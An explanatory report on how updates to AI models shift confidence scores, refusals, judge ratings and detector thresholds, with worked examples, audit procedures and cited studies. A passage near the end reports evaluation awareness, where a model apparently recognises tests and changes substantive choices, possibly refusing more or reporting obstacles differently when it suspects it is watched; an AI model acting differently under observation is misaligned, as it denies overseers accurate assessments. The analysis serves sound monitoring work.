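|---|---|---|
| Answers from the small model, unchecked | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Errors among them | 300 | 540 |
| Answers from the larger model, checked | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors among them | 400 | 160 |
| Accuracy of all answers before review | 93% | 93% |

The system makes 700 errors either way, so its average accuracy hasn't changed. But reviewers used to catch 400 of those errors and now catch only 160, so the number that reach customers rises from 300 to 540. This can happen even if the new small model is better than the old one. It might make only 240 errors on the 6,000 requests the old model kept. The other 300 would come from 3,000 harder requests it now also keeps because its confidence is higher.

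An engineer reading the company's records might wrongly conclude that the larger model had deteriorated. The model hasn't changed, but its error rate has risen from 10% to 16% because it now gets only the hardest requests. The review queue also appears to work better than before, because a reviewer now finds an error in about one answer in six instead of one in ten, but the damage is in the answers that nobody checks.

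The same gap distorts later decisions if the company uses reviewers' corrections to set its next threshold or train its next model. Those corrections now come from 1,000 unusually hard requests a day, and none cover the 3,000 requests that no longer go to review.

A drop in confidence can instead overload the reviewers. If the new small model passed on 7,000 requests a day and reviewers could check only 4,500, the backlog would grow by 2,500 a day. The company would have to delay answers, hurry its reviewers or lower the threshold without knowing what that would let through.

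Review queues are sensitive to shifts in the confidence scale because confidence usually separates right from wrong answers only moderately well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward (2026)* reports that AUROC typically falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, cutting an error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers. A company that reviews answers instead of discarding them would have to send those valid answers to human reviewers. Many right answers would then fall on each side of its threshold, and a small change in the scale could move many cases into or out of review.

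### Agents that take many steps

An agent uses its confidence many times within one task. Hu and colleagues stress that agents repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, verify a result or ask for help. If an update makes an agent more confident, it may skip checks that the old version would have made, and later steps may then build on errors those checks could have caught.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, errors at different steps are independent, and any uncaught error ruins the result. The old version makes an error on 5% of steps and catches 80% of its errors by checking when it is unsure. This leaves an uncaught error in 1% of steps, so about 82% of tasks succeed (0.99²⁰). The new version makes an error on only 4% of steps, but it checks less and catches only half of its errors. This leaves an uncaught error in 2% of steps, so about 67% of tasks succeed (0.98²⁰). A benchmark that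 scored single steps without the checking would show accuracy improving from 95% to 96%.

Real errors aren't independent, and an agent sometimes catches an early mistake at a later step, but a later step can also hide it. If an agent misreads a figure in step 3 and then does the arithmetic correctly in step 15, it may have good reason to be confident in that arithmetic. A reader who sees only "95% sure" beside the final total can't tell that this confidence covers just the last calculation. A program that escalates tasks based on their final confidence will have the same problem, unless it also records how sure the agent was at step 3.

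## Testing whether a new version has changed a signal

Before switching versions, a team that relies on a model's signals can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare how often each signal is right. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) recommend this to researchers who use language models to label text in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*. They advise keeping a fixed set of test items, rerunning it whenever the provider, version or settings change, and pausing or reversing the switch if reliability falls materially. For long projects, they also suggest scheduled checks, for example every quarter.

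### Building and running an anchor set

The fixed test inputs are called anchors, and the team has to know the right answer or risk level for each one. They should come from the team's own work, because one update can affect two tasks differently. The Qwen update made ratings of research proposals about a third of a standard deviation more lenient, but Zhang and Yang detected no effect when the same two versions reviewed computer code.

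A small random sample may lack the cases the test needs. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors at random, 62% of the draws lacked the mix of sound and flawed items needed to check whether the model could tell them apart. Choosing a set number of each type is safer. A refusal test needs benign, borderline and dangerous requests, and a test of stated confidence needs easy and hard questions, including some that the old version gets wrong.

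Both versions should then run with identical settings, including the amount of reasoning. Camuffo and colleagues had GPT-5 compare two business plans 120 times with little reasoning and 120 times with a lot, and the average score rose from 54.6 to 65.0. A team that had also changed the version could easily have attributed the rise to that. Sometimes the old settings aren't available. When Zhang and Yang tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's interface rejected the temperature setting, which controls randomness, so they used the default for both. If the new version needs a new prompt, the team can run both versions with both prompts to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the version.

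Each version should answer every anchor several times, because a model can give different answers to the same input. If both versions get a question right 80% of the time and each answers once, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that only the old version is right, which looks like a negative flip even though nothing has changed. Rankings also vary between runs. In Zhang and Yang's Qwen comparison, the update changed 37% of the top 30% of proposals, but two runs of the same version also differed on 24% or 29% of them, depending on the version.

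The team can then compare the signals it uses:

| Signal | Compare between versions | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Share of right answers at each confidence level that triggers an action | The variation expected by chance at that sample size |
| Refusals | Refusal rate at each level of risk, and which prompts changed | Prompts that change between runs of one version |
| Scores and ratings | Agreement in ranking, and items that cross the threshold | Agreement between two runs of one version |

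Changes in accuracy at a high confidence level are hard to detect with a small set of anchors. Suppose the old version is right on 57 of the 60 anchors it answers with at least 90% confidence, and the new version is right on 81 of 90. The error rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance. Detecting such a doubling four times out of five takes about 430 high-confidence answers from each version, all to different questions. Asking 86 questions five times each gives much less information than asking 430 questions once each.

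The team should also record whether the model or a classifier declined each request, and which model answered, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the classifier for a change in the model.

### An audit with three questions

Zhang and Yang designed an audit of about 200 model calls for teams that use a language model to score things. A team answers three questions in order, each with its own remedy.

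| Question | Warning sign on the anchors | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Have the scores lost resolution? | More than half the anchors get the same score, or separation is below 0.30 | Don't deploy the new version |
| Has the order changed beyond noise? | The two versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version do | Rescore the items with the new version, or keep the old one |
| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of anchors cross the pass mark | Recalibrate using the anchors |

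Separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors, divided by the spread of scores within each group. Checking for a loss of resolution comes first because such a loss makes the other two questions pointless.

The first check has two warning signs because separation can be unreliable when scores have collapsed. Mistral's new version had a separation of 0.24, just below the limit. When Zhang and Yang repeatedly resampled the anchors, separation alone flagged this version in only 51% of the samples. The second sign was clearer, as about 90% of the anchors had the same score, far above the limit of one half.

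About 24 well-chosen anchors are enough when the new version still works properly. For the Qwen and Gemma updates, samples of 16 to 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as the full set of 48 at least 94% of the time. It took 32 anchors to recognise Mistral's collapse in every sample, even with both warning signs. A result close to a limit needs a larger test. For the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 12.5% of anchors crossed the pass mark, just above the 10% limit, and smaller samples agreed with the full set only about 70% of the time.

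The second check is probably too strict as written, because it would require rescoring after all three open-model updates and the GPT update. In each case, the versions' rankings agreed less than repeat runs did, even for Qwen's update, which Zhang and Yang classify as mainly a change of origin. For the GPT update, rank agreement on the anchors was 0.85 between versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between runs of each version. But when Zhang and Yang tested their rules on that update, they applied only the limits for separation and for crossing the pass mark, so the outcome was recalibration.

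A team using this audit should therefore decide in advance how much extra reordering it can accept. A team that picks the top 30% of items may accept very little, while one that only needs items to fall on the right side of a pass mark can accept more, as long as the reordering is far from the mark.

### How well the audit has worked

Zhang and Yang set the numerical limits by convention and formalised them after they had data from the open models. The audit's success on those models is therefore weak evidence that it will work elsewhere. They then froze the limits and tested them on two new model pairs, GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's "flash" model with its "pro" model. Under the rules, neither pair showed a loss of resolution and both needed recalibration, and the data supported that diagnosis.

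However, the anchors were a poor guide to the size of the change. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on 220 other proposals. Only 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark, compared with 32.7% of the other proposals. Recalibrating with the anchors helped, but 19.1% of decisions on the other proposals still differed. The Gemma anchors, by contrast, had overstated the shift. A team can use a small audit to choose a remedy, but it needs a larger sample of ordinary cases to estimate how many decisions will change.

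Switching to another company's model usually disrupts a signal more than updating within one family. Zhang and Yang compared twelve such switches among their open models. The top 30% changed by 20 to 64 percentage points beyond the noise between repeat runs, compared with 12 to 35 for updates within a family. They haven't tested the audit itself on a real switch between companies.

### Whether the product or its judge has changed

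Many companies use a strong language model, called a judge, to score their product's answers continuously. If the average score falls, the product may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter after an update. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell these two causes apart.

The company keeps a fixed set of items, called anchors, that people have already scored. While the judge scores new answers from the product, it also regularly rescores one of the anchors. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's and the human scores on them grows or shrinks, the judge must have changed.

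Li measures the evidence for such a change with a series of imaginary bets. Each bet starts with 1 unit of wealth. To test whether the judge has become more lenient, every rescored anchor multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(g − g₀), where g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and g₀ is the average of g before monitoring began. The size of the bet, λ, may depend only on earlier results. For example, if g₀ is 0.5, λ is 1, and the judge gives an anchor 0.9 when the human score is 0.5, then g is 0.7 and the wealth grows by 20%. A second bet with the sign reversed tests whether the judge has become stricter.

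If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and each bet's expected wealth stays at 1. The chance that a bet's wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. In one of Li's tests the judge gave five kinds of score, which made ten bets, so the chance of any false alarm was at most 10%. This limit holds however long the monitoring lasts and however often someone checks the results.

Ordinary significance tests don't have this property, because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. Li also tried the common practice of repeating a test at the 5% level each time a new result arrives, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

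A separate monitor detects falls in the product's scores. If the anchors raise an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the product monitor does, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the product monitor raises an alarm and the anchors don't raise one within that period, the verdict is that the product changed. The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the product monitor may raise its alarm first.

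Li tested the method on two public datasets, one of rated chatbot answers and one of rated summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection took a median of about 500 items for chatbot answers and about 555 for summaries. No run wrongly attributed the change to the product, but this error was easy to avoid because the new judge was more lenient and the product monitor detects only falls.

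A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the product's scores. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method identified the judge change in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs, the product had also become worse. The method reports only a judge change in such cases, so a team that gets this result has to check the product separately.

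The 10% limit covers only false reports that the judge has changed. The chance of mistaking a change in the judge for a change in the product has no similar limit, and it depends on how quickly rescoring the anchors reveals the judge's change. Li's main tests used 200 anchors and rescored one for every five items. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 items, the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed. Those runs used an artificial shift in scores and a waiting period of 50 items.

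The method can also miss real declines in the product. In the main set-up, it detected 41 of 60 declines in chatbot answers and 56 of 60 in summaries. It cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, since a cheaper model scored most of them. A change in the judge that affects only one topic is harder to detect because the anchors cover all topics together. The human scores can also become outdated if the company's idea of a good answer changes.

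### Predicting which answers will get worse

A team may also want to know which of the new version's answers are most likely to be negative flips, so that it can review them or use the old version instead. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu tested several ways to predict negative flips on six benchmarks and six pairs of open models. Five pairs were updates between similar versions, and the sixth was a much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

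They began with the new version's confidence, based on its token probabilities, and measured whether adding another signal improved the prediction. One of these signals, likelihood drift, compares how probable each version finds the text the new version wrote:

drift = average over tokens of [log p_new(token) − log p_old(token)].

A high value means the new version assigns a much higher probability to its own answer than the old version does, so the update has probably changed the model's behaviour on that input. A related signal compares the two versions' probabilities for many possible next tokens, instead of only the one in the text.

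The best predictor depended on the task. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the new version's confidence alone predicted negative flips with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old version had answered correctly. Confidence was also usually enough on GSM8K's school-level maths problems. On the harder MATH problems, the likelihood-based signals improved the prediction for three of the five ordinary updates. They also gave the most frequent improvements on code, but the results varied between updates and the code tests were small. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

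Sheng and Lu's explanation, which they haven't tested, is that a multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, so confidence in that decision captures most of the risk. A program, they suggest, can look fluent throughout and still fail because of one line.

Reviewing only the questions on which the old version had low confidence is not a reliable alternative. Low confidence predicted negative flips well on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84, but on the programming tasks in HumanEval the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.64, which is close to chance.

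Prediction is also harder in everyday use, when nobody knows which old answers were right. On all MMLU-Pro questions, including those the old version got wrong, the AUROC of the new version's confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. One likely reason is that the new version also has low confidence on questions both versions get wrong, which aren't negative flips. The AUROC of likelihood drift fell less in some cases, such as from 0.80 to 0.76 for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 on HumanEval.

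Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear benefit. In that case, the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 on HumanEval, likelihood-based selection caught 29.4% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Going back to the old version also loses some of the new version's corrections, which can cancel the gain. Sheng and Lu chose the signal for each case after seeing the results, so a team choosing in advance would probably do worse.

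Most of these methods are unavailable to customers of closed models. Likelihood drift requires both versions to score the same text and split it into the same tokens. Other signals Sheng and Lu tested use the model's attention weights or internal activity, which customers of closed models can't see. Calculating the new version's confidence requires only the token probabilities of its own answer, which some closed models return. The results may not carry over to current commercial models, because the open models they tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without a separate reasoning phase.

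### What tests before a switch can miss

An anchor set can easily miss a problem that affects few inputs. If a new version wrongly refuses one kind of request that makes up 0.1% of a company's traffic, a random set of 48 requests has about a 5% chance of containing at least one example. The team can add rare cases to the set, but only those it already knows are important.

Test results can also become outdated after release, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic said it was working to reduce false positives as quickly as it could. A customer who measured Fable 5's refusals during launch week was therefore testing filters that Anthropic already intended to change.

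Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two are again one model with different safeguards, so a laboratory that tests refusals on Mythos can't assume that colleagues using Fable will see the same refusals. Refusal tests need repeating on the product people use, even when its name hasn't changed.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic has acknowledged that this affects how confident it can be in its own safety assessments. It used tools that read the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, to look for signs that the model had treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and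 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Without one, a customer can't correct for it. A model that suspects a test might refuse more dangerous requests than usual, or report obstacles that it would otherwise leave out.

Comparing two versions on the same anchors removes this problem only if both recognise the test equally often and react the same way. If the new version recognises it more often, the comparison may overstate the difference in ordinary use or hide a real one. Anthropic's percentages come from its own audits, so the rate on a customer's anchors could be quite different. Anchors taken from real requests, with their usual context and formatting, are probably harder to recognise than exam-style questions.

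## Carrying decision thresholds over to a new version

If a new version shifts its scores without reordering them, each customer can pick a new threshold, but that takes a long time when hundreds of customers have built rules around the old scores. A provider can instead publish a score with a fixed meaning and, for every release, refit the conversion from the model's raw output to that score. A customer who blocks everything at 0.5 or above can then keep that rule.

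### A score tied to the false-positive rate

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes such a score for security detectors. Berlin works on AI security at Cisco, where detectors need frequent retraining because attacks keep changing. The fixed meaning is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that score at or above a given value. For each release, the provider takes three steps:

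- Run the new detector on a large set of harmless inputs.
- Sort the raw scores from highest to lowest. The k-th highest of n scores then marks a false-positive rate of about k/n.
- Convert that rate to a published score, using a table that stays the same for every release.

The table below gives the fixed conversion and, where Berlin tested it, the result on data that played no part in the fitting.

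| Published score | Harmless inputs at or above it | Raw score in Berlin's test | Rate on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 100% | | |
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.0008 | 10.053% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 0.0036 | 1.023% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.0207 | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.9993 | 0.0093% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% | | |
| 0.95 | 0.0001% | | |
| 1.00 | None | | |

In the test, about 60 of the 59,706 harmless inputs used for fitting had a raw score of 0.0207 or more. That is a rate of 0.1%, so a raw score of 0.0207 became a published score of 0.5. If the 60th highest raw score in the next release were 0.3, then 0.3 would become 0.5. Between the table's rows, the method interpolates on a logarithmic scale, so a rate of 0.03% gives a published score of about 0.60. The provider fits each release directly to the table rather than to the previous release, so errors don't build up across updates.

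The number of harmless inputs limits the precision. If the true rate is p, a set of n harmless inputs produces np false positives on average, with a standard deviation of about √(np). Two standard deviations are then a fraction r = 2/√(np) of the average, which gives Berlin's planning rule:

n ≈ 4/(r²p).

To set a threshold that 0.1% of harmless inputs score above, to within a quarter of that rate either way, a provider needs 4/(0.25² × 0.001) = 64,000 harmless inputs. About 64 of them should score above the threshold, and the count will usually fall between 48 and 80, or 0.075% to 0.125%. A rate of 0.001% requires 6.4 million inputs for the same relative precision.

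The held-out errors were small. The result for 0.01% is the least certain because it is based on only 13 false positives among 139,315 harmless inputs, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.005% and 0.016%. Berlin also writes that 24 of the harmless inputs used for fitting shared the top score. That would mean no threshold could give a false positive rate between zero and 0.04%, which conflicts with the reported result at 0.01%.

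The test used a single detector, a simple statistical model trained on a public set of card transactions. Berlin didn't retrain or replace it, and the test didn't involve a language model. The results support the conversion on new data of the same kind, but they don't establish that a customer's threshold still works after a real update.

### The same repair after language model updates

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) comes closer to addressing that question. It studies probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model without changing the probe or threshold. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates of public models.

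Replacing a base model with its chat version usually raised the false-positive rate. The largest rise, for Mistral-7B, was from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the probe's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks prompts, fell by only 0.006. Four of the updates were between released chat versions, which is closer to what most customers experience. One more than doubled the false-positive rate and two changed it little. The fourth, from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, cut false positives by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. AUROC again barely changed, so a team that checked only AUROC would have missed both this drop and the earlier rise in false positives.

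Shire and Kim then reset the threshold by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model. In the nine comparisons where they report this repair, most of them from a base model to a chat version, the false-positive rate averaged 0.98 to 1.02 times its target. These are averages over many random splits of the data, but a team would reset its threshold only once. By Berlin's rule, a team using 1,000 prompts can set a 1% rate only to within about 63% either way, so one reset could easily leave the actual rate at 0.5% or 1.5%.

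Resetting the threshold also doesn't restore detection. After the Mistral-7B update with the largest rise, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the corrected threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

### Choosing what to hold constant

A fixed false-positive rate is only one of the things a provider can promise users. Suppose a service receives 99,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, and a new version separates them better than the old one. The provider can carry the threshold over in three ways, shown here with invented figures.

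| | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | All flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 990 | 510 | 1,500 | 34% |
| New version, same false-positive rate | 990 | 790 | 1,780 | 44% |
| New version, same number of flags | 760 | 740 | 1,500 | 49% |
| New version, same share of correct flags | 1,650 | 850 | 2,500 | 34% |

When a model improves, a provider can't keep the number of flags, the false-positive rate and what a flag indicates about a request all the same. Only the last row preserves what a flag indicates. A team with enough reviewers for 1,500 cases may still prefer to keep the number of flags the same, and a company that worries most about annoying its customers may prefer to keep the same false-positive rate.

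Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, holds the number of flags steady. In its system, which Correia, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, describe, banks write their own rules around a risk score and Feedzai replaces the models behind it. The final step, quantile mapping, finds where a raw score ranks in a bank's recent traffic and returns the score at the same rank in a fixed reference distribution. Between stored ranks, it draws a straight line:

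published score = R₁ + (y − S₁) × (R₂ − R₁)/(S₂ − S₁).

Here y is the raw score, S₁ and S₂ are the nearest stored raw scores below and above it, and R₁ and R₂ are the reference scores at the same ranks. For example, suppose 1% of a bank's transactions get a raw score above 0.40 and 0.5% get one above 0.60, and the reference scores at those ranks are 0.90 and 0.95. A raw score of 0.50 then becomes 0.925.

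This method needs no labels, which matters in fraud detection because a bank may not learn for weeks that a payment was fraudulent. It does need a lot of traffic. The sample-size rule is almost the same as Berlin's, but it counts all inputs instead of only harmless ones. If the target is to flag 1% of transactions, keeping the actual rate between 0.9% and 1.1% with 95% confidence takes a sample of about 38,000 transactions.

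Correia and colleagues report that when Feedzai added a third model to a pair already in use, the old score mapping would have put about 35% too many transactions in the lowest tenth of the scale and too few in every higher tenth. They conclude that fixed thresholds would have raised too few alerts, although one of their figure captions describes too many. With a refitted mapping, the scores stayed close to the reference distribution for three months. The new combination also caught 1.1 percentage points more of the fraud at a 1% false-positive rate. The mapping did not affect this gain, because it leaves the order of transactions unchanged. Feedzai saved ten weeks by not asking clients to adjust their thresholds. Sift's *Models in Disguise* (2017) had already described reshaping a new fraud model's scores to match the old distribution.

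Credit scoring has a longer tradition of fixing the odds instead. DZone's *credit scoring analytics and scorecard development* gives a typical scale, in which 600 points stand for odds of 50 to 1 that a borrower will repay and every 20 points double the odds:

score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds/50).

A score of 620 then means odds of 100 to 1, and 580 means 25 to 1, whichever model produced it. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) describes a way to fit a new score to an existing one so that they have the same odds at a base score and the same number of points doubles those odds. Lenders who change scores face the choice in the table above. VantageScore's *New Score in Lender Strategy* (2015) advises them to look for the new score with either the same default rate or the same number of people as the old cut-off, which are two different scores if the new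 model is better.

Examination boards equate tests for a similar reason. If one year's exam is harder, a mark of 55 on it may show the same ability as a 60 on the previous year's, and the board can estimate this from questions that both exams share. When a model changes, anchor inputs serve as the shared questions. But equating assumes that both exams test the same thing, and that assumption fails if the new model version gives more weight to novelty and less to soundness than the old one did.

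### Mapping confidence to accuracy

For a language model's stated confidence, a fixed chance of being right plays the role of fixed odds. An operator runs the new version on questions with known answers, measures how often it is right at each stated confidence level, and reports that rate instead of the stated level. If the operator refits this conversion after every update, a reported 90% continues to mean a 90% chance of being right.

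The first such conversion can mislead existing users. If they have learned that "90%" from the old version means about 70%, they will keep discounting the numbers after they become accurate. An operator could avoid this by continuing to display "90%" on answers that are right 70% of the time, but new users would then take the number at face value. It seems better to switch to accurate numbers, tell users, and keep that scale from then on.

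An operator who needs only a rule for accepting answers can limit the error rate among the accepted ones. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) do this in *SHIFT-JEV* for small language models that choose among listed options. They try thresholds from strict to lenient on labelled examples and stop at the first one that might let through too many errors. With a 10% target and 90% confidence, a threshold that accepts 100 answers passes if 5 are wrong and fails if 6 are, since a model with a true error rate of 10% would make 6 or fewer errors about 12% of the time. They set new thresholds whenever they retrain the model.

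This guarantee covers only inputs like the labelled examples. When Saeed and colleagues tested their method on other kinds of input, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. With simpler confidence scores and the same kind of threshold, it exceeded the target in 5 to 15.

### What a mapping can't repair

No mapping of this kind can restore a ranking that the update has changed. Matching the distributions, for example, keeps the same number of customers above 800, but they may be different customers. FICO's *Rank Distillation* points out that this can upset rules that combine a score with another condition. A bank might block cash withdrawals of more than $200 abroad when the fraud score is above 800. If it chose $200 by looking at the customers whom the old model scored above 800, the limit may suit the new group badly.

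A collapsed scale is worse because no mapping can separate proposals that have the same score, as 93% of research proposals did after the Mistral update. An operator could break the ties at random to accept the usual number, but chance would then decide most of the acceptances.

The data used for fitting must also resemble the traffic that follows. When Feedzai takes on a new client, it has no traffic from that client, so it starts with a default mapping. For one client, the top tenth of the scale then received about 18 times as many transactions as intended. Fitting the mapping to the client's own data reduced the error for scores between 0.7 and 0.8 from 207% to 7%.

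Matching distributions is especially risky when the share of harmful inputs changes. Shire and Kim set a new threshold by flagging the same share of unlabelled traffic as before the update. This worked when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the extra harmful prompts took up most of the permitted flags and pushed the threshold higher. On one of their two datasets, the probes then caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts, and when the harmful share was 25%, they caught 4% to 5%. A provider who refits during a wave of attacks could weaken a detector while its alert count looks normal. Fitting on harmless inputs alone avoids this, but someone must first establish that those inputs are harmless.

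An overall flag rate can also hide a larger change in one group of prompts. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, Shire and Kim's probe flagged 1.17 times as many ordinary harmless prompts as before, but 2.18 times as many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Resetting the threshold to restore the overall rate would probably leave most of the increase for dangerous-sounding prompts.

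### Patients without laboratory results

*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such a hidden loss can be in hospital risk models. The researchers used records of 78,475 emergency visits to predict, three hours after arrival, which patients the hospital would admit. They compared two ways of updating an older model. One retrained it on the same kinds of data, and the other also added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by then. Each model put the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk on an alert list.

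| | All admitted patients caught | Admitted patients without laboratory results caught |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the old kinds of data | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Updated with laboratory results | 38.4% | 4.2% |
| Same update, separate thresholds | 38.1% | 18.7% |

The update flagged more of the patients who went on to be admitted than ordinary retraining did, but it flagged very few patients who had not had lab tests. Each test run included about 889 patients without lab tests who were later admitted. The update flagged 38 of them, compared with 167 after ordinary retraining. For each one it stopped flagging, it flagged about three more admitted patients who did have lab tests.

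This happened even though the updated model was better calibrated for patients without laboratory results. It predicted an average admission risk of 26.7% for them, compared with 33.9% from the retrained model, and 22.7% were admitted. Much of the loss arose because the updated model learned that doctors tend not to order tests for patients who seem less ill. That is true on average, but it doesn't help identify the seriously ill patients among those without tests, and the updated model ranked patients within this group no better than the retrained one did. Doctors who relied on the list to catch untested patients therefore lost most of that protection.

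The remedy keeps the new scores but gives patients without laboratory results the same share of the list they had after ordinary retraining. Siddappa and colleagues wrote down their predictions before training any model on data from a second hospital, and the result was almost the same. The catch rate for patients without laboratory results fell from 22.6% to 4.9%, and separate thresholds brought it back to 22.4%.

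Separate thresholds can still leave gaps. At the first hospital, the catch rate for Black patients without laboratory results was 14.2% after retraining, 3.9% after the update and 11.7% with separate thresholds. Reserving the old share also preserves any unfairness in the old list, so someone has to decide whether that share was right. The study used past records and simple numerical models, and it counted missed alerts but did not establish that any patient was harmed. Its outcome depends partly on doctors' decisions, because they may order tests for patients they already plan to admit.

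Providers of language models could likewise set separate thresholds by language, subject or type of customer. Each group then needs its own calibration data, so for five languages at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Berlin's rule would require 320,000 harmless inputs instead of 64,000.

### Training the new version to agree with the old one

A developer can try to prevent reordering and negative flips during training. For image classifiers, Yan and colleagues proposed positive-congruent training, which teaches the new model to copy the old one on the examples the old one got right. For language models, according to Sheng and Lu, Echterhoff and colleagues' *MUSCLE* (2024) trains a small added component, called a compatibility adapter, to reduce negative flips between versions. *RAGFlip* (2026) summarises a method from Schumann and colleagues (2024) that interpolates between the weights of two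 models to reduce negative flips while keeping the updated model's gains.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers that gain new categories, when negative flips are most likely. Its method preserves the margin by which the model tells the old categories apart. Doing only this would put the new categories at a disadvantage, so the model also learns from two teacher models to balance the old and new categories.

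Agreement has a price, which Siddappa and colleagues measured. One of the methods they tested, from earlier work by Ötleş and colleagues, minimises

α × (prediction error) + (1 − α) × (1 − C).

C is computed from pairs of one patient who had the outcome and one who didn't. It is the share of pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new model also ranks correctly. A smaller α puts more weight on agreement. A perfect copy of the old model would score C = 1 and fix none of its mistakes, so Siddappa and colleagues also counted corrections. Among patients without laboratory results, the plain update corrected 14.2% of the pairs that the old model had ranked wrongly, and the version trained for agreement corrected about 5.6%. The version trained for agreement caught 11.3% of the admitted patients in this group, better than 4.2% but well short of 18.8%.

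Even when two model versions rank the patients within a group in the same order, the group's place on a shared list can change. Siddappa and colleagues froze the old model and added only a term for laboratory results. Patients without results stayed in exactly the same order relative to each other, but the catch rate was still only 7.3% because other patients moved past them.

Two versions of a language model can also give the same answers with different confidence. To keep confidence stable, a developer would have to include it in the training target, but copying the old version's confidence would copy its errors too. Customers of closed models can't use any of these training methods on the provider's updates.

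### Sending some inputs back to the old version

A customer who still has access to both versions can choose between them for each request. Compared with using only the new version, this reduces errors by the number of negative flips it avoids (requests only the old version gets right) minus the number of corrections it loses (requests only the new version gets right). Suppose the customer sends 100 of 1,000 requests to the old version. If only the old version is right on 12 of them and only the new version is right on 15, the customer ends up with three more errors.

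Catching many flips therefore doesn't guarantee a net gain. Sheng and Lu found no clear net gain in two cases, although the better signal caught 40.0% of the flips on school-level maths after the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, and 30.8% on a set of programming tasks after the update from Llama 3 to 3.1.

The same score may also mean different things in the two versions. Siddappa and colleagues kept the old model's scores for patients without laboratory results and used the new model's scores for everyone else. The catch rate for those without results was 13.9%, about two-thirds of the way from the plain update's rate to ordinary retraining's. An operator who mixes versions should convert each version's scores to a common scale before applying one threshold to both.

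A system can also withhold a doubtful answer instead of replacing it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses a single model and sets the threshold for withholding according to how many originally correct answers the system would lose. This avoids running two versions, but it adds a new reason for declining, and users may mistake a withheld answer for a judgement that their request was harmful.

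### Refusals without a score

A customer usually sees only whether the model refused, so there is no scale to adjust. After an update, the customer can remeasure how often refused requests are risky and change how refusals are handled, for example by no longer sending every one to a safety officer. This corrects how the customer interprets a refusal, but it can't restore the old division between refused and answered requests.

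Repeating a request gives a rough score, the share of attempts that end in refusal. Repetition costs several times as much as a single attempt, and it can't distinguish by risk between requests that the model always refuses. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 refused every dual-use biology prompt in RefusalBench on every attempt.

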